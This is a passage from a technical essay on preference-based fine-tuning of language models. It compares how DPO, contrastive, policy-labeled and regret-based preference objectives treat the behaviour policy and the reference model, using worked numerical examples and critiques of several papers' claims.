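| Second step left | −3 | −0.09 |

If the random robot continues, the first step left causes most of the drop in its chance of arriving, cutting it from one in eight to one in 32. The second step cuts it to zero. The judge would still be more likely to prefer the clip that goes right, but with probability 0.75 instead of 0.95.

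CPL assumes the middle column applies to every clip, whether an expert or a robot acting randomly produced it. If judges adjust their expectations to the policy they think they are watching, two identical clips from different policies can get different labels. The loss can't represent this difference because it doesn't include the policy's identity.

### For complete responses, the advantages add up to the reward

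The question of who continues disappears once a response is finished and nothing follows it. A language model chooses its tokens at random, but each chosen token leads to exactly one next state, the text so far with that token added. Without discounting, the optimal advantage of the token chosen at step t is therefore

A*(s_t, a_t) = r_t + V*(s_(t+1)) − V*(s_t).

In the sum over a whole response, the value of each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel. The value after the final token is 0, because there is no more reward to earn. This leaves

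sum of optimal advantages = total reward − V*(prompt).

Two responses to the same prompt have the same V*(prompt), so this term cancels when a judge compares them. Knox and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that the regret and partial-return models then give identical predictions. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives the version with a KL penalty, in which each token's advantage is β log(π*/π_ref). The sum of these advantages over the tokens is DPO's implicit reward for the response, and V*(prompt) is the term β log Z(x) from the original derivation.

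The earlier example with three responses illustrates the sum. The rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, the reference policy is uniform and β is 1. Suppose A is a single token, while B and C have two tokens each and share the first.

| Step | Reward | Value before | Value after | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.31 | 0 | 0.69 |
| First token of B and C | 0 | 1.31 | 0.62 | −0.69 |
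| Second token of B | 1 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Second token of C | 0 | 0.62 | 0 | −0.62 |

The totals are 0.69 for A, −0.31 for B and −1.31 for C, the same implicit rewards that DPO gave before. The predicted label probabilities are also the same, so the loss and the role of μ in it don't change. A developer who uses DPO on complete responses doesn't have to decide which derivation is right.

The token-level version gives meaning to individual tokens' scores. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on preferences between whole summaries, then showed it a summary with two errors, a wrong salary and a wrong job level. The scores of the tokens containing the errors stood out. They present this as a qualitative example, not a measurement of how reliably DPO finds mistakes.

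### Where the two derivations part

Suppose a judge compares an unfinished response, consisting of the first token shared by B and C, with the complete response C. Both have a partial return of 0, so the reward-based account predicts an even split. Their optimal advantages are −0.69 and −1.31, so the regret-based account gives the unfinished response a 65% chance of winning because it could still become B.

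A DPO-like loss on fragments adds up log-ratios, which are optimal advantages under the optimal policy. It therefore suits judges who consider the best continuation. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example of what can happen when judges use partial return. In a good state, staying carries a small penalty and moving carries none, but moving leads to a bad state where every step carries a penalty of 1 point. A judge who compares single steps by reward alone prefers moving. A learner that interprets these labels as optimal advantages will leave the good state.

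The derivations also differ in how they treat chance. Suppose an agent buys a lottery ticket in each of two runs and wins in only one. The optimal advantage of buying is the same in both runs because it averages over all possible draws. The log-probability of buying is also the same, so a loss built from such log-probabilities predicts that each run is equally likely to be preferred, whatever policy the developer trains, but a judge who looks at outcomes will prefer the winning run.

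Language models face this kind of chance when a user replies or a tool returns a result. If judges favour lucky outcomes in such tasks, there may be no policy that fits all their labels, and how often μ produces each pair can then affect the learned policy.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues define a third measure, change in expected return, for judges who care about outcomes. It equals the partial return plus V* at the end of the segment minus V* at the start. When transitions are deterministic, this is the same as the sum of optimal advantages, which is why the two measures were indistinguishable in the delivery-van study. When transitions involve chance, luck can raise the score, since the winner ends in a better state than the loser.

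### When the judge is wrong about the future

All the measures that include V* assume the judge can predict what an optimal policy would achieve. Marklund and Van Roy drop this assumption. They propose that judges compare bootstrapped returns,

sum of r over the segment + V(final state),

where V is the judge's own estimate of future reward and can be wrong. It can also describe any continuation the judge has in mind, including one by the behaviour policy. *SP3O* (2026) also seeks a middle ground between partial return and regret, with a preference model that includes a version of Q but makes fewer assumptions than the regret model.

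Marklund and Van Roy illustrate the difference with a robot looking for treasure on a grid, where each step loses 1 point. One segment takes a single step to the left edge, and the other takes two steps towards the treasure. A judge who wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right, close to the treasure, may prefer the first segment. A learner that knows the real layout and assumes the choice reflects optimal advantage must conclude that the judge attaches a large reward to moving left. Under the bootstrapped-return model, the learner can attribute the choice to a high V at the left edge and still learn that the judge wants the treasure.

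Their alignment theorem gives conditions under which this separation works. It assumes that some reward function describes the person's preferences over complete, infinite futures. It also assumes that the person imagines the same policy and the same rules of the world following every segment, and that the starting state has no lasting effect on how often each state occurs in that imagined future. Under these assumptions, if functions r and V together reproduce all the person's preferences between segments, r correctly ranks the infinite futures, even if the imagined rules are wrong.

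In a simulation on a 5-by-5 grid, two artificial judges had the same goal, but one believed that the robot could pass through walls. The method recovered the shared reward function from either judge's choices. It needed about 15,000 comparisons of three-state segments to reduce the typical error to 0.1, with rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when the judge's estimates of the future varied more from state to state, and faster when both segments ended in the same state, because V then cancels.

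Ignoring the judge's beliefs can make the learned reward depend on the behaviour policy μ. Suppose action a has reward 0 and action a′ has reward 0.5. In one pair of segments, a leads to a state that the judge values at 1, and a′ leads to a state that the judge values at −1. The judge prefers the segment containing a with probability 0.82. If this pair is common enough in the data, a learner that assumes partial return will assign a higher reward to a than to a′. Under another behaviour policy, whose segments paired these actions with other final states, the learner could assign the higher reward to a′.

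The bootstrapped-return model also covers judges who use partial return, since V can be 0 everywhere. If judges use optimal advantages, the model recovers a suitable reward function only when their beliefs about the world are correct.

Ordinary DPO data cannot separate an annotator's goals from their beliefs in this way. Each response to a prompt ends in its own state, so the labels determine only the sum of the response's reward and the annotator's estimate of what comes next. If the response ends the task, that estimate should be 0. In a conversation, an annotator may prefer a clarifying question because they expect a good answer to follow, and DPO will make such questions more likely even if the trained model can't provide that answer.

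## In what sense does a regret-based objective aggregate behaviour policies?

A regret-based objective aggregates behaviour policies if its best policy is a weighted mixture of the policies behind the preferred segments. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (PPL; Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) derives an objective with this property, but PPL trains with a different loss. It records which policy produced each segment and includes that policy in the loss. If judges' preferences follow the PPL model, this loss is lowest at the optimal policy π*, whatever mixture of policies produced the data.

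### When a poor policy looks like bad luck

PPL addresses what Cho and colleagues call likelihood mismatch, in which a learner mistakes differences between policies for chance in the environment. Their example has two states, s_1 and s_2. Data from the optimal policy favour s_1, with a score of +20, while data from a worse policy favour s_2, with a score of +10. To complete the example, suppose s_2 is worth 10 under both policies, and s_1 is worth 20 under the optimal policy but nothing under the worse one.

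Policy labels let a learner work out that s_1 is the better state for a policy that acts well there. Without them, the learner finds that s_1 sometimes leads to 20 and sometimes to 0. If it assumes that a single policy produced all the data, it must attribute the difference to chance. When three quarters of the visits to s_1 come from the worse policy, the learner estimates that s_1 is worth 5 on average and chooses s_2.

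Some of the same researchers return to the problem in a later paper, *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026), where they call the result "MDP indistinguishability". A Markov decision process (MDP) is a formal description of an environment, and preference data without policy labels can fit several of them equally well.

The mismatch arises only if the preference labels reflect what the behaviour policy achieved. Contrastive preference learning (CPL) assumes that judges credit each action with the best possible continuation. Such judges would value a move to s_1 at 20 whichever policy made it, so missing policy labels would do no harm. The case for PPL therefore depends on how people judge, which the example can't show.

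### Regret that depends on the behaviour policy

PPL defines the regret of action a in state s as

regret = V*(s) − Q^μ(s, a),

where Q^μ(s, a) is the value of taking the action and then following μ. CPL instead scores the action by its optimal advantage, Q*(s, a) − V*(s). The name "regret" does not settle which quantity a paper uses: the "regret-based model" in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) is the optimal advantage, with no behaviour policy in it.

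The robot in the earlier example had six moves to reach a charging point four steps to its right, worth 3 points. If the robot moves at random and we leave out the entropy bonus, its total regret is 4.2 for two steps right and 5.9 for two steps left. A judge who follows the PPL model therefore prefers the clip that goes right with probability 0.84. With optimal advantages, the probability was 0.95.

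If an expert had taken the same two steps, the regret would be 0. The PPL judge would prefer the expert's clip to the random robot's with probability 0.99, although the two clips look identical. To judge this way, a person would have to know which policy produced each clip, or guess it from other evidence.

The random robot's regret of 4.2 is larger than the 3 points at stake because each step's regret includes all the mistakes μ is expected to make afterwards. Adding the regrets of two steps therefore counts the robot's later mistakes twice.

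### From regret to a divergence between policies

To train a policy directly, Cho and colleagues need to express regret in terms of policies alone. They use the same entropy bonus as CPL. In this section, γ is the discount factor, so a reward l steps ahead counts γ^l times as much as an immediate one.

The derivation starts from two facts. For the optimal policy,

V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − β log π*(a|s)

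for every action a. For the behaviour policy,

V^μ(s) = Σ μ(a|s) [ Q^μ(s, a) − β log μ(a|s) ].

Because the expression for V*(s) holds for every action, it also holds on average over the actions of μ. Subtracting V^μ(s) from that average gives

V*(s) − V^μ(s) = β KL( μ(·|s) ‖ π*(·|s) ) + Σ μ(a|s) [ Q*(s, a) − Q^μ(s, a) ].

The loss in value from following μ therefore has two parts. One is the divergence between the two policies in the current state, and the other is the loss still to come. Since Q* and Q^μ include the same immediate reward, they differ only in what follows:

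Q*(s, a) − Q^μ(s, a) = γ · average over next states s′ of [ V*(s′) − V^μ(s′) ].

Substituting each equation into the other, one step at a time, leaves a sum of divergences:

Q*(s, a) − Q^μ(s, a) = β D(μ ‖ π*; s, a),

where

D(μ ‖ π*; s, a) = average over futures produced by μ of Σ_{l≥1} γ^l KL( μ(·|s_l) ‖ π*(·|s_l) ).

Cho and colleagues call this the policy deviation theorem. The sum starts one step ahead, at l = 1, because the action in the current state is already fixed.

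The formula holds in a small example. Suppose an action leads to a final choice between "yes" and "no", worth 2.20 and 0 points, with β = 1 and no discounting. The optimal policy chooses "yes" with probability 0.9. The state's value, including the entropy bonus, is 2.30 under this policy and 1.79 under a behaviour policy that chooses each answer with probability 0.5. The difference is 0.51, which equals the KL divergence of (0.5, 0.5) from (0.9, 0.1).

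The PPL theorem extends a known identity for the values of states. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) used this identity in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, under the name "soft sub-optimality". *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* (2021) lists it among standard results. Applying the identity to the states that follow an action gives the PPL theorem. Cho and colleagues prove their version differently, by showing that Q^μ is the only fixed point of an operator, and they use it to build a preference loss.

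The last step is to write the regret as V* − Q* plus Q* − Q^μ. The optimal policy's equation gives the first difference and the theorem gives the second, so

−regret = β [ log π*(a|s) − D(μ ‖ π*; s, a) ].

The reward no longer appears, which matters because many rewards lead to the same optimal policy. They all have the form

r(s, a) = β log π*(a|s) + b(s) − γ · average of b(s′),

where b can be any function of the state. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, obtain the same family when inferring rewards from behaviour, and need an extra condition to select one member. Regret needs no such condition, because changing b shifts V*(s) and Q^μ(s, a) by the same amount.

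### The loss that PPL trains

PPL puts the trained policy π in place of π* and applies the Bradley–Terry model to the total negative regret of each segment. Write μ⁺ for the policy that produced the preferred segment and μ⁻ for the one that produced the rejected segment. The loss for one pair is −log σ(Δ), where Δ is β times the sum over steps of

log π(a⁺|s⁺) − log π(a⁻|s⁻) − D(μ⁺ ‖ π; s⁺, a⁺) + D(μ⁻ ‖ π; s⁻, a⁻).

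The two logarithms are the CPL score. The two divergences, which Cho and colleagues call contrastive KL regularisation, pull π towards μ⁺ and push it away from μ⁻ in the states that each policy would later visit.

Computing D exactly would require running the behaviour policy forward from every step of every segment. PPL instead uses the next L steps of the recorded segment as a single sample of the future, drops the discount and divides by L. With L = 0, only the CPL score remains.

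Cho and colleagues give two versions of this approximation. In one, each divergence becomes log(μ(a|s)/π(a|s)) for the recorded action. The probabilities under μ are then constants, so they change a pair's weight but not the direction in which it moves the policy. In the other, the score contains the full KL divergence at each recorded state, so the update also depends on actions that μ might have taken but did not.

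### Identical texts, different scores

Kim, Cho and colleagues adapt the theory to language models by replacing the entropy bonus with a KL penalty towards the reference policy. The negative regret becomes

β [ log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) − D(μ ‖ π*; s, a) ].

If the whole response counts as one action, nothing follows it, so D is zero and the score doesn't depend on the behaviour policy μ. If each token or reasoning step is an action, the score depends on μ, even for a finished response.

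In the earlier example with three responses, A was a single token, while B and C had two tokens each and shared the first. After that shared token, the optimal policy π* continues to B with probability 0.73, the strong writer with probability 0.75, and the weak writer with probability 0.16. The writers' divergences from π* are therefore about 0.001 and 0.72, so the token-level score of B is 0.72 lower when the weak writer produced it. A judge who followed this model would prefer the strong writer's copy of B 67% of the time, although the two copies are identical.

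The regret-based objective conflicts with a condition of the reward-model derivation, that the label depends only on the prompt and the two texts. Kim, Cho and colleagues argue that people judge a partial solution by imagining how it will continue and comparing it with alternatives. That is a plausible reason to consider the future of an unfinished response, but a weaker reason to mark down a finished one because its policy would probably have ended it badly, since the judge can read the actual ending.

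### Where the aggregation claim comes from

Corollary 3.6 in the PPL paper concerns a different objective. It treats negative regret as a reward, adds an entropy term and averages over preferred segments only. The quantity to maximise is the average of

−regret(s⁺, a⁺) − β log π(a⁺|s⁺),

where the regret is calculated as if π were optimal. Substituting the formula for regret gives

β log π(a⁺|s⁺) − β D(μ⁺ ‖ π; s⁺, a⁺) − β log π(a⁺|s⁺) = −β D(μ⁺ ‖ π; s⁺, a⁺).

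Maximising this objective is therefore the same as minimising the average divergence from the policies that produced the preferred segments. On this basis, the appendix describes regret-based DPO as a process that "aggregates the behavior policies underlying the given dataset".

Rejected segments have no effect beyond losing the comparison. The objective does not push the learned policy away from μ⁻, and a behaviour policy whose segments are never preferred has no influence.

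The entropy term also removes the part of the regret that makes the preferred action more likely. The term is unusual because it averages −log π(a|s) over actions in the dataset, whereas the entropy of π averages it over actions that π itself would choose. Suppose the random robot takes two steps right and its clip wins. The CPL score would make steps to the right more likely. The objective in the corollary instead moves the policy towards what the robot generally does in the states that follow, which is to move left half the time.

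The resulting objective is a form of imitation, because minimising KL(μ ‖ π) has the same solution as supervised training on unlimited actions sampled from μ. Preferences determine which policies to imitate and how much weight each one gets, but not which of a policy's actions to keep.

If the whole response is treated as a single action, the objective is zero for every policy, so it doesn't rank any policy above another. If each token is treated as an action, the prompt is never a later state, so the objective doesn't directly constrain the first token.

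### When the policies disagree

Suppose the continuations of two preferred segments reach the same state equally often, and two actions are available there. Behaviour policy μ_1 takes them with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and μ_2 with probabilities (0.2, 0.8), so no single policy can match both.

For any policies μ_i with weights w_i that add up to 1, let m be the mixture Σ w_i μ_i. Then

Σ w_i KL(μ_i ‖ π) = Σ w_i KL(μ_i ‖ m) + KL(m ‖ π).

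Only the last term depends on π, and it is zero when π = m. The best policy is therefore the weighted mixture m, here (0.55, 0.45). The table compares this mixture with copying either policy alone. Divergences are in nats (natural logarithms).

| Trained policy | KL(μ_1 ‖ π) | KL(μ_2 ‖ π) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of μ_1, (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 1.36 | 0.68 |
| Copy of μ_2, (0.2, 0.8) | 1.15 | 0 | 0.57 |
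| Mixture, (0.55, 0.45) | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The direction of the divergence matters. Minimising the average of KL(π ‖ μ_i) would give a normalised geometric mean instead, which is (0.6, 0.4).

With many states, each has its own mixture. A policy's weight in a state is its share of the discounted visits that all the continuations make to that state. If only one of the policies reaches a state, the best policy copies that one exactly there. This is common in text, because a state is everything written so far and two writers soon produce different openings. A flexible enough model could then imitate each writer after that writer's openings, and would have to mix the two only where their openings coincide.

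According to the appendix, the minimum occurs if and only if π gives each preferred action the same probability as the policy that produced it. The example contradicts the "only if" part. If both policies' preferred segments include the first action in the shared state, π would have to give that action a probability of both 0.9 and 0.2. No policy can do this, yet the objective still has a minimum at 0.55.

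The "if" part fails too, because D leaves out the state in which the preferred action was taken. A policy can match every recorded action in that state and still differ from μ⁺ in the states that follow. The minimum can be zero only if all the behaviour policies that reach a state agree on what to do there.

### The trained loss does not take an average

PPL's training loss gives a different result from the corollary. Suppose judges compare two clips that show the same action, one from μ_1 and one from μ_2. The action leads to the shared state from the last example, where the task ends after one more choice. Let β = 1 with no discounting. Since the clips are identical, the logarithms in Δ cancel and only the divergences remain. The table gives the probability that each objective's best policy assigns to the first action, with D calculated exactly.

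| How often the clip from μ_1 wins | Objective in Corollary 3.6 | PPL loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 75% | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| 90% | 0.83 | 0.97 |

Under the corollary, the result is always a mixture of the behaviour policies, so its probability stays between 0.2 and 0.9. The PPL loss doesn't impose this limit. It fits the difference between the two divergences to the observed win rate, and when μ_1 wins 90% of the time, the best fit is more extreme than either behaviour policy. If μ_1 always won, the loss would keep falling as the probability approached 1.

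These solutions are correct if the judges follow the PPL model. A judge whose optimal policy takes the first action with probability 0.86 would prefer the clip from μ_1 about 75% of the time, and minimising the loss recovers that policy. As with DPO, changing the mixture of behaviour policies changes the weights of the pairs but not the policy that minimises the loss.

The result is less exact in practice because the L-step approximation changes the score. Cho and colleagues also halve the rejected segment's score in their offline experiments, a safeguard taken from CPL. Both changes can move the minimum away from π*, but neither turns the loss into an average of the preferred policies.

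### Why a mixture need not be optimal

If every preferred segment comes from the optimal policy, the mixture is also optimal. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that this condition rarely holds in practice.

Suppose the first action in the shared state earns 1 point and the second earns nothing. Then μ_1 earns 0.9 on average, μ_2 earns 0.2 and the equal mixture earns 0.55. Over longer futures, the mixture still earns the weighted average of its components' rewards. This is because each policy's weight in a state is its share of the visits to that state, so the mixture visits each state as often as its components do on average. When all the policies start from the same states, the mixture cannot earn more than the best of them.

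The mixture gains from the entropy bonus because it is more varied than its components. The gain at the shared state is 0.28β, where 0.28 is the divergence remaining at the minimum. With β = 0.25, the gain is about 0.07 points, far less than the 0.35 points of reward lost by using the mixture instead of μ_1. The optimal policy would take the first action with probability 0.98.

Cho and colleagues conclude that a fixed dataset limits what preference training can achieve. In their view, the trained policy is already optimal for the reward it implies, so running reinforcement learning on that reward would add nothing. To improve further, developers need to run new policies and collect preferences on the results.

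The advice is sound, though the corollary is not the best argument for it. The second table shows that the PPL loss can find a policy outside the range of the behaviour policies without new data, but it can't evaluate an action that none of them takes. Suppose a third action is available in the shared state, and both μ_1 and μ_2 give it zero probability. The mixture does too, even if that action is the best of the three. The PPL loss in the identical-clip example depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the other two actions, so it leaves the third action's probability undetermined. New rollouts from a policy that tries the third action would let judges compare it with the others.

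New rollouts would not help much under the corollary's objective alone. If every preferred segment came from the current policy, that policy would already minimise the divergence, and each round of training could leave it unchanged. To improve the policy, training has to favour the better actions within the policy's own behaviour. The log π(a⁺|s⁺) term does this, but the corollary cancels it.

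## Does DPO assume that its reference model wrote the responses?

DPO can work correctly on responses that its reference model did not write. If the labels depend only on the prompt and the two texts, and the other conditions of the reward-model derivation hold, the reference policy π_ref and the behaviour policy μ may be unrelated. Three papers seem to contradict this. The original DPO procedure samples both responses from π_ref, but this is advice about coverage. The paper on policy-labeled preference learning (PPL) presents DPO as the special case in which μ equals π_ref, and a later paper by some of the same researchers holds that DPO treats the data as coming from the model being trained. Both claims concern judges who take into account which policy wrote each response.

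### What the DPO paper recommends

Rafailov and colleagues note that developers would like to reuse public datasets instead of sampling and labelling new responses. If the SFT model that wrote such a dataset is available, they use it as π_ref. If it isn't, they train a substitute to maximise the likelihood of the preferred responses. This is meant to reduce the shift between the "true reference distribution" and the π_ref that DPO uses.

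The choice of reference matters because the target policy π* is π_ref reweighted by exp(r/β). In the earlier example, responses A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0, and β is 1. The table shows the target for three choices of reference, assuming the weak writer produced all the data.

| Reference policy | Its probabilities for A, B, C | DPO's target |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
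| The weak writer | 0.050, 0.150, 0.800 | 0.234, 0.259, 0.507 |
| Fitted to the preferred responses | 0.084, 0.202, 0.714 | 0.329, 0.292, 0.379 |

With unlimited labels, DPO learns the same rewards in every row and only applies them to a different policy.

The fitted reference is not a copy of μ. It learns the distribution of winners, which gives each response a probability of

2 · μ(y) · (win rate of y against μ),

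where a tie with an identical response counts as half a win. The recipe therefore uses the preferences twice, once to fit π_ref and again in DPO itself. In the example, this raises the final probability of A from 0.234 to 0.329.

When π_ref is fitted to the winning responses, it never makes a response more than twice as likely as μ does, because a win rate cannot exceed 1. An unrelated reference model could make a response vastly more likely than μ does. The bound helps because the coverage guarantees for RLHF weaken when μ covers π_ref poorly. Matching the reference to the data therefore makes it more likely that the labels concern responses the trained model might give, although the labels can identify the rewards without this match.

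### When regret reduces to DPO's score

Kim and colleagues call their regret-based method for language models regret-based preference optimisation (RePO). It scores an action by its negative regret,

β [ log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) − D(μ ‖ π*; s, a) ].

The first term is local. The second, the future term, adds up the divergences between μ and π* in later states.

If μ equals π*, those divergences are all zero and only the local term remains. DPO's implicit reward is the sum of the local terms over the tokens of a response. During training, the current policy π stands in for π*, so the future term disappears when μ equals π. This is why Kim and colleagues write that "DPO implicitly treats the behavior policy as on-policy".

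No fixed dataset can satisfy that assumption for long, because π changes with every update. Responses from π_ref satisfy it at the first update, when π is still a copy of π_ref, but stop satisfying it as π moves away from π_ref.

The assumption is also stronger than necessary. The loss contains only the difference between the two responses' scores, so DPO's formula is correct whenever the two responses' future terms have the same sum.

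How much the missing term matters depends on which policy wrote the responses. Suppose that, in the token-level version of the example with a uniform reference policy, judges follow RePO's model but a developer trains on their labels with ordinary DPO. The future term lowers the scores of B and C by the same amount, which DPO incorrectly treats as a lower reward.

| Who wrote all the responses | Future term for B and C | Policy that DPO learns for A, B, C |
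|---|---|---|
| The optimal policy π* | 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| The strong writer | 0.001 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| The reference policy π_ref | 0.12 | 0.691, 0.226, 0.083 |
| The weak writer | 0.72 | 0.803, 0.144, 0.053 |

Under these judges, data from π_ref do not make DPO exact, and data from a policy close to π* are better. A gains in the last two rows because it ends after one token, so the policy that generates it cannot make a mistake at a later token.

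The problem disappears if the whole response counts as one action, because there is then no future term. It also disappears if judges score the finished text without considering its source, even when the developer computes the loss token by token.

In their main text, Kim and colleagues also warn that when many policies produced the data, DPO can suffer from likelihood mismatch, which means mistaking differences between policies for chance. In an appendix, they acknowledge that text generation doesn't have the kind of mismatch caused by random transitions. Their argument for language models therefore depends on how people judge responses.

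### Does PPL become DPO when μ equals π_ref?

Cho and colleagues state that PPL "recovers the original DPO formulation" if the reference policy generated the segments, but their formulas give a different result. PPL uses an entropy bonus instead of a penalty for diverging from π_ref, so its local term is log π(a|s), and the reference policy can enter only through the future term.

In its exact form, that term is an average of KL(π_ref ‖ π) over continuations that π_ref might write, and it does not depend on the tokens that followed in the recorded response. The penalty in DPO's derivation uses the opposite direction, KL(π ‖ π_ref).

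A resemblance to DPO appears only after PPL's L-step approximation. With μ = π_ref, the score of step t, leaving out the factor β, becomes

log π(a_t|s_t) + (1/L) Σ_{l=1}^{L} log( π(a_{t+l}|s_{t+l}) / π_ref(a_{t+l}|s_{t+l}) ).

Each step after the first L falls within the look-ahead of exactly L earlier steps. When we add up the scores for the whole segment, its log-ratio therefore appears L times with a weight of 1/L, so it counts once in total. The first L steps count for less, and the very first does not count at all. Apart from these opening steps, the future terms add up to DPO's score.

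However, the local terms remain. Each later step contributes 2 log π − log π_ref in total, where DPO would have log π − log π_ref. This equals DPO's score with twice the penalty strength β and a reference proportional to the square root of π_ref. Taking the square root flattens a policy, turning probabilities of (0.05, 0.15, 0.80) into about (0.15, 0.26, 0.59). To get ordinary DPO, a developer would have to delete the local terms and restore full weight to the opening steps. A uniform π_ref also brings the score close to DPO's, because both parts of the total are then log π plus a constant, but β is still doubled.

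RePO has π_ref in its local term, but setting μ = π_ref does not turn it into DPO either. Its estimator averages the future log-ratios over the remaining tokens, so later tokens appear in more of these averages and with larger weights. In a 100-token response, the first token's log-ratio has a total weight of 1 and the last token's has a total weight of about 6.2. The average weight is just under 2.

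Setting μ equal to the trained policy removes the future term from both methods, so RePO becomes DPO and PPL becomes contrastive preference learning. So if judges follow the regret model, RePO's description of DPO is the accurate one.

### Regret for a response that is already finished

RePO's loss adds up the regret of every step, including when the response is complete. The consequences are easier to see in terms of values. For each step,

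Q^μ − V* = (Q* − V*) − (Q* − Q^μ).

Over a complete response, the first differences add up to the total reward minus V*(prompt), as in the earlier section on regret. In text without discounting, the second difference is the shortfall V* − V^μ in the state that the step leads to. So

sum of negative regrets = total reward − V*(prompt) − Σ [ V*(s) − V^μ(s) ],

where the last sum runs over all the intermediate states. The score deducts what the writer was likely to lose from each of those points onwards, whether or not the writer lost it.

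This example uses a maths problem with five steps, where a correct answer earns 1 point and any error makes the answer wrong. It leaves out the KL penalty to keep the arithmetic simple. An unreliable writer gets each step right with probability 0.8 but happens to produce a correct solution. After the first step, its chance of finishing correctly is 0.41, so the shortfall is 0.59. The next three shortfalls are 0.49, 0.36 and 0.20. The four add up to 1.64, so the correct solution scores −1.64. A reliable writer gets each step right with probability 0.99 but makes a mistake in the last one. Its first four shortfalls add up to 0.10 and the mistake adds 1, so its wrong solution scores −1.10. A judge who followed this model would prefer the wrong answer 63% of the time.

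It is hard to see why someone who had read both solutions to the end would do that. A reader may still mark down a step that looks like a lucky guess, but it would look just as lucky whoever wrote it. The deduction makes more sense if the judge is choosing which model to rely on in future.

The labels in RePO's dataset of maths problems cannot contain the deduction, because they don't depend on who wrote the solution. An automatic check compares each final answer with the correct one, and any correct solution is preferred to any incorrect one. If the future term improves training on these data, the reason must be something other than correcting the model of the judge.

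Kim and colleagues also offer a lemma to show that regret favours finished solutions over unfinished ones. It states that the regret of a correct final step is no greater than the average regret at any earlier point, provided that μ is closer to π* than to π_ref. But that average is

β [ KL(μ ‖ π*) − KL(μ ‖ π_ref) + average of D ],

and the condition makes the difference between the first two terms negative, where the proof needs it to be positive. Suppose μ equals π* and the final step is a formality that both π* and π_ref write with certainty. The final regret is then 0, while the average at an earlier point where the two policies differ is below 0, so the lemma fails as stated.

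### When the reference prefers the rejected response

The probabilities that π_ref assigns to the two responses affect training regardless of who wrote them. DPO gives the pair the weight σ(−β(Δ − Δ_ref)), where Δ = log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x) is the trained policy's margin for the preferred response and Δ_ref is the same margin under the reference.

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* that DPO loses training signal too early on pairs where Δ_ref is negative, a problem they call "premature satisfaction". Suppose β = 1, Δ_ref = −3 and training has raised Δ to −1. The pair's weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12, although the policy still makes the rejected response 2.7 times as likely as the preferred one. A loss without a reference would give the pair a weight of 0.73.

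With the more usual β of 0.1, the weight in this example would fall only to 0.45. But margins between whole responses are often much larger than 3. If Δ_ref were −47 and training had raised Δ to −1, the weight would be about 0.01.

The slowdown is what the RLHF objective requires. Its optimal policy has a margin of

Δ* = Δ_ref + ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) / β.

If judges prefer the first response 88% of the time, the reward gap is 2 and Δ* in the example is −1. At that point the training updates from labels favouring each response balance, and DPO has reached its target. The objection is really to the KL penalty, which may hold the model closer to π_ref than a developer wants.

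A negative Δ_ref is common and is weak evidence about who wrote the responses. Yuan and colleagues measured it on UltraFeedback for three versions of Llama 3 8B, and even the best-aligned reference gave the rejected response a higher probability in about 45% of pairs. If preferences were unrelated to a model's probabilities, the figure would be about half, even for responses the model wrote itself. Length also affects Δ_ref, because every extra token lowers a response's total log-probability. A 300-token response averaging −0.5 per token has a total of −150, and a 200-token response averaging −0.6 has a total of −120. If judges prefer the longer one, Δ_ref is −30, even though the longer response has the higher average log-probability per token.

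### Does DPO's equivalence with RLHF depend on the reference?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, go further. They claim that the two methods optimise equivalent objectives if and only if

Δ_ref > −( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) / β

for every pair in the data. By the formula for Δ*, this is the condition for the RLHF-optimal policy to make the preferred response the more likely one.

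The condition correctly identifies when RLHF's solution still favours the rejected response, but it does not distinguish cases where DPO and RLHF agree from cases where they differ. Both examples in the table have β = 1 and a reward gap of 2.

| Labels for the pair | Δ_ref | Does the condition hold? | RLHF's best margin | DPO's best margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many, 88% for the first response | −3 | No | −1 | −1 |
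| One, for the first response | 0 | Yes | 2 | Infinite |

Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the algebra behind DPO is valid whatever the sign of Δ*. Their claim that the objectives diverge assumes that DPO's best margin is infinite. This is true for an unrestricted policy when each pair has a single label, but then DPO differs from RLHF for every value of Δ_ref. The difference comes from the one-sided label, which the reward-model derivation already rules out.

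The condition can fail even when π_ref wrote every response. When the weak writer is both the writer and the reference, Δ_ref for A over C is log(0.05/0.80), or −2.77, while the reward gap divided by β is only 2, so the target in the first table makes C about twice as likely as A.

Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of pairs violated the condition for Llama 3 8B Instruct at β = 0.1. Δ_ref had a standard deviation of 47, whereas the reward gap divided by β averaged only 0.20. The gap itself therefore averaged 0.02, which under Bradley–Terry means the preferred response wins 50.5% of the time. The reward scores were probably on a narrower scale than the formula requires, which would inflate the violation rate. If the margins are roughly normal and the true gaps are nearer 2, the rate would be about 30%.

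### What happens when developers change the reference

To test the effect of a bad reference, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on rejected responses from part of the dataset. They then ran DPO on the rest, using the resulting model as both the reference and the starting point. They compared DPO with their own method, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), which requires an extra margin on each pair before reducing that pair's weight. The scores are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

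| Share of data used to spoil the reference | Pairs violating the condition | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
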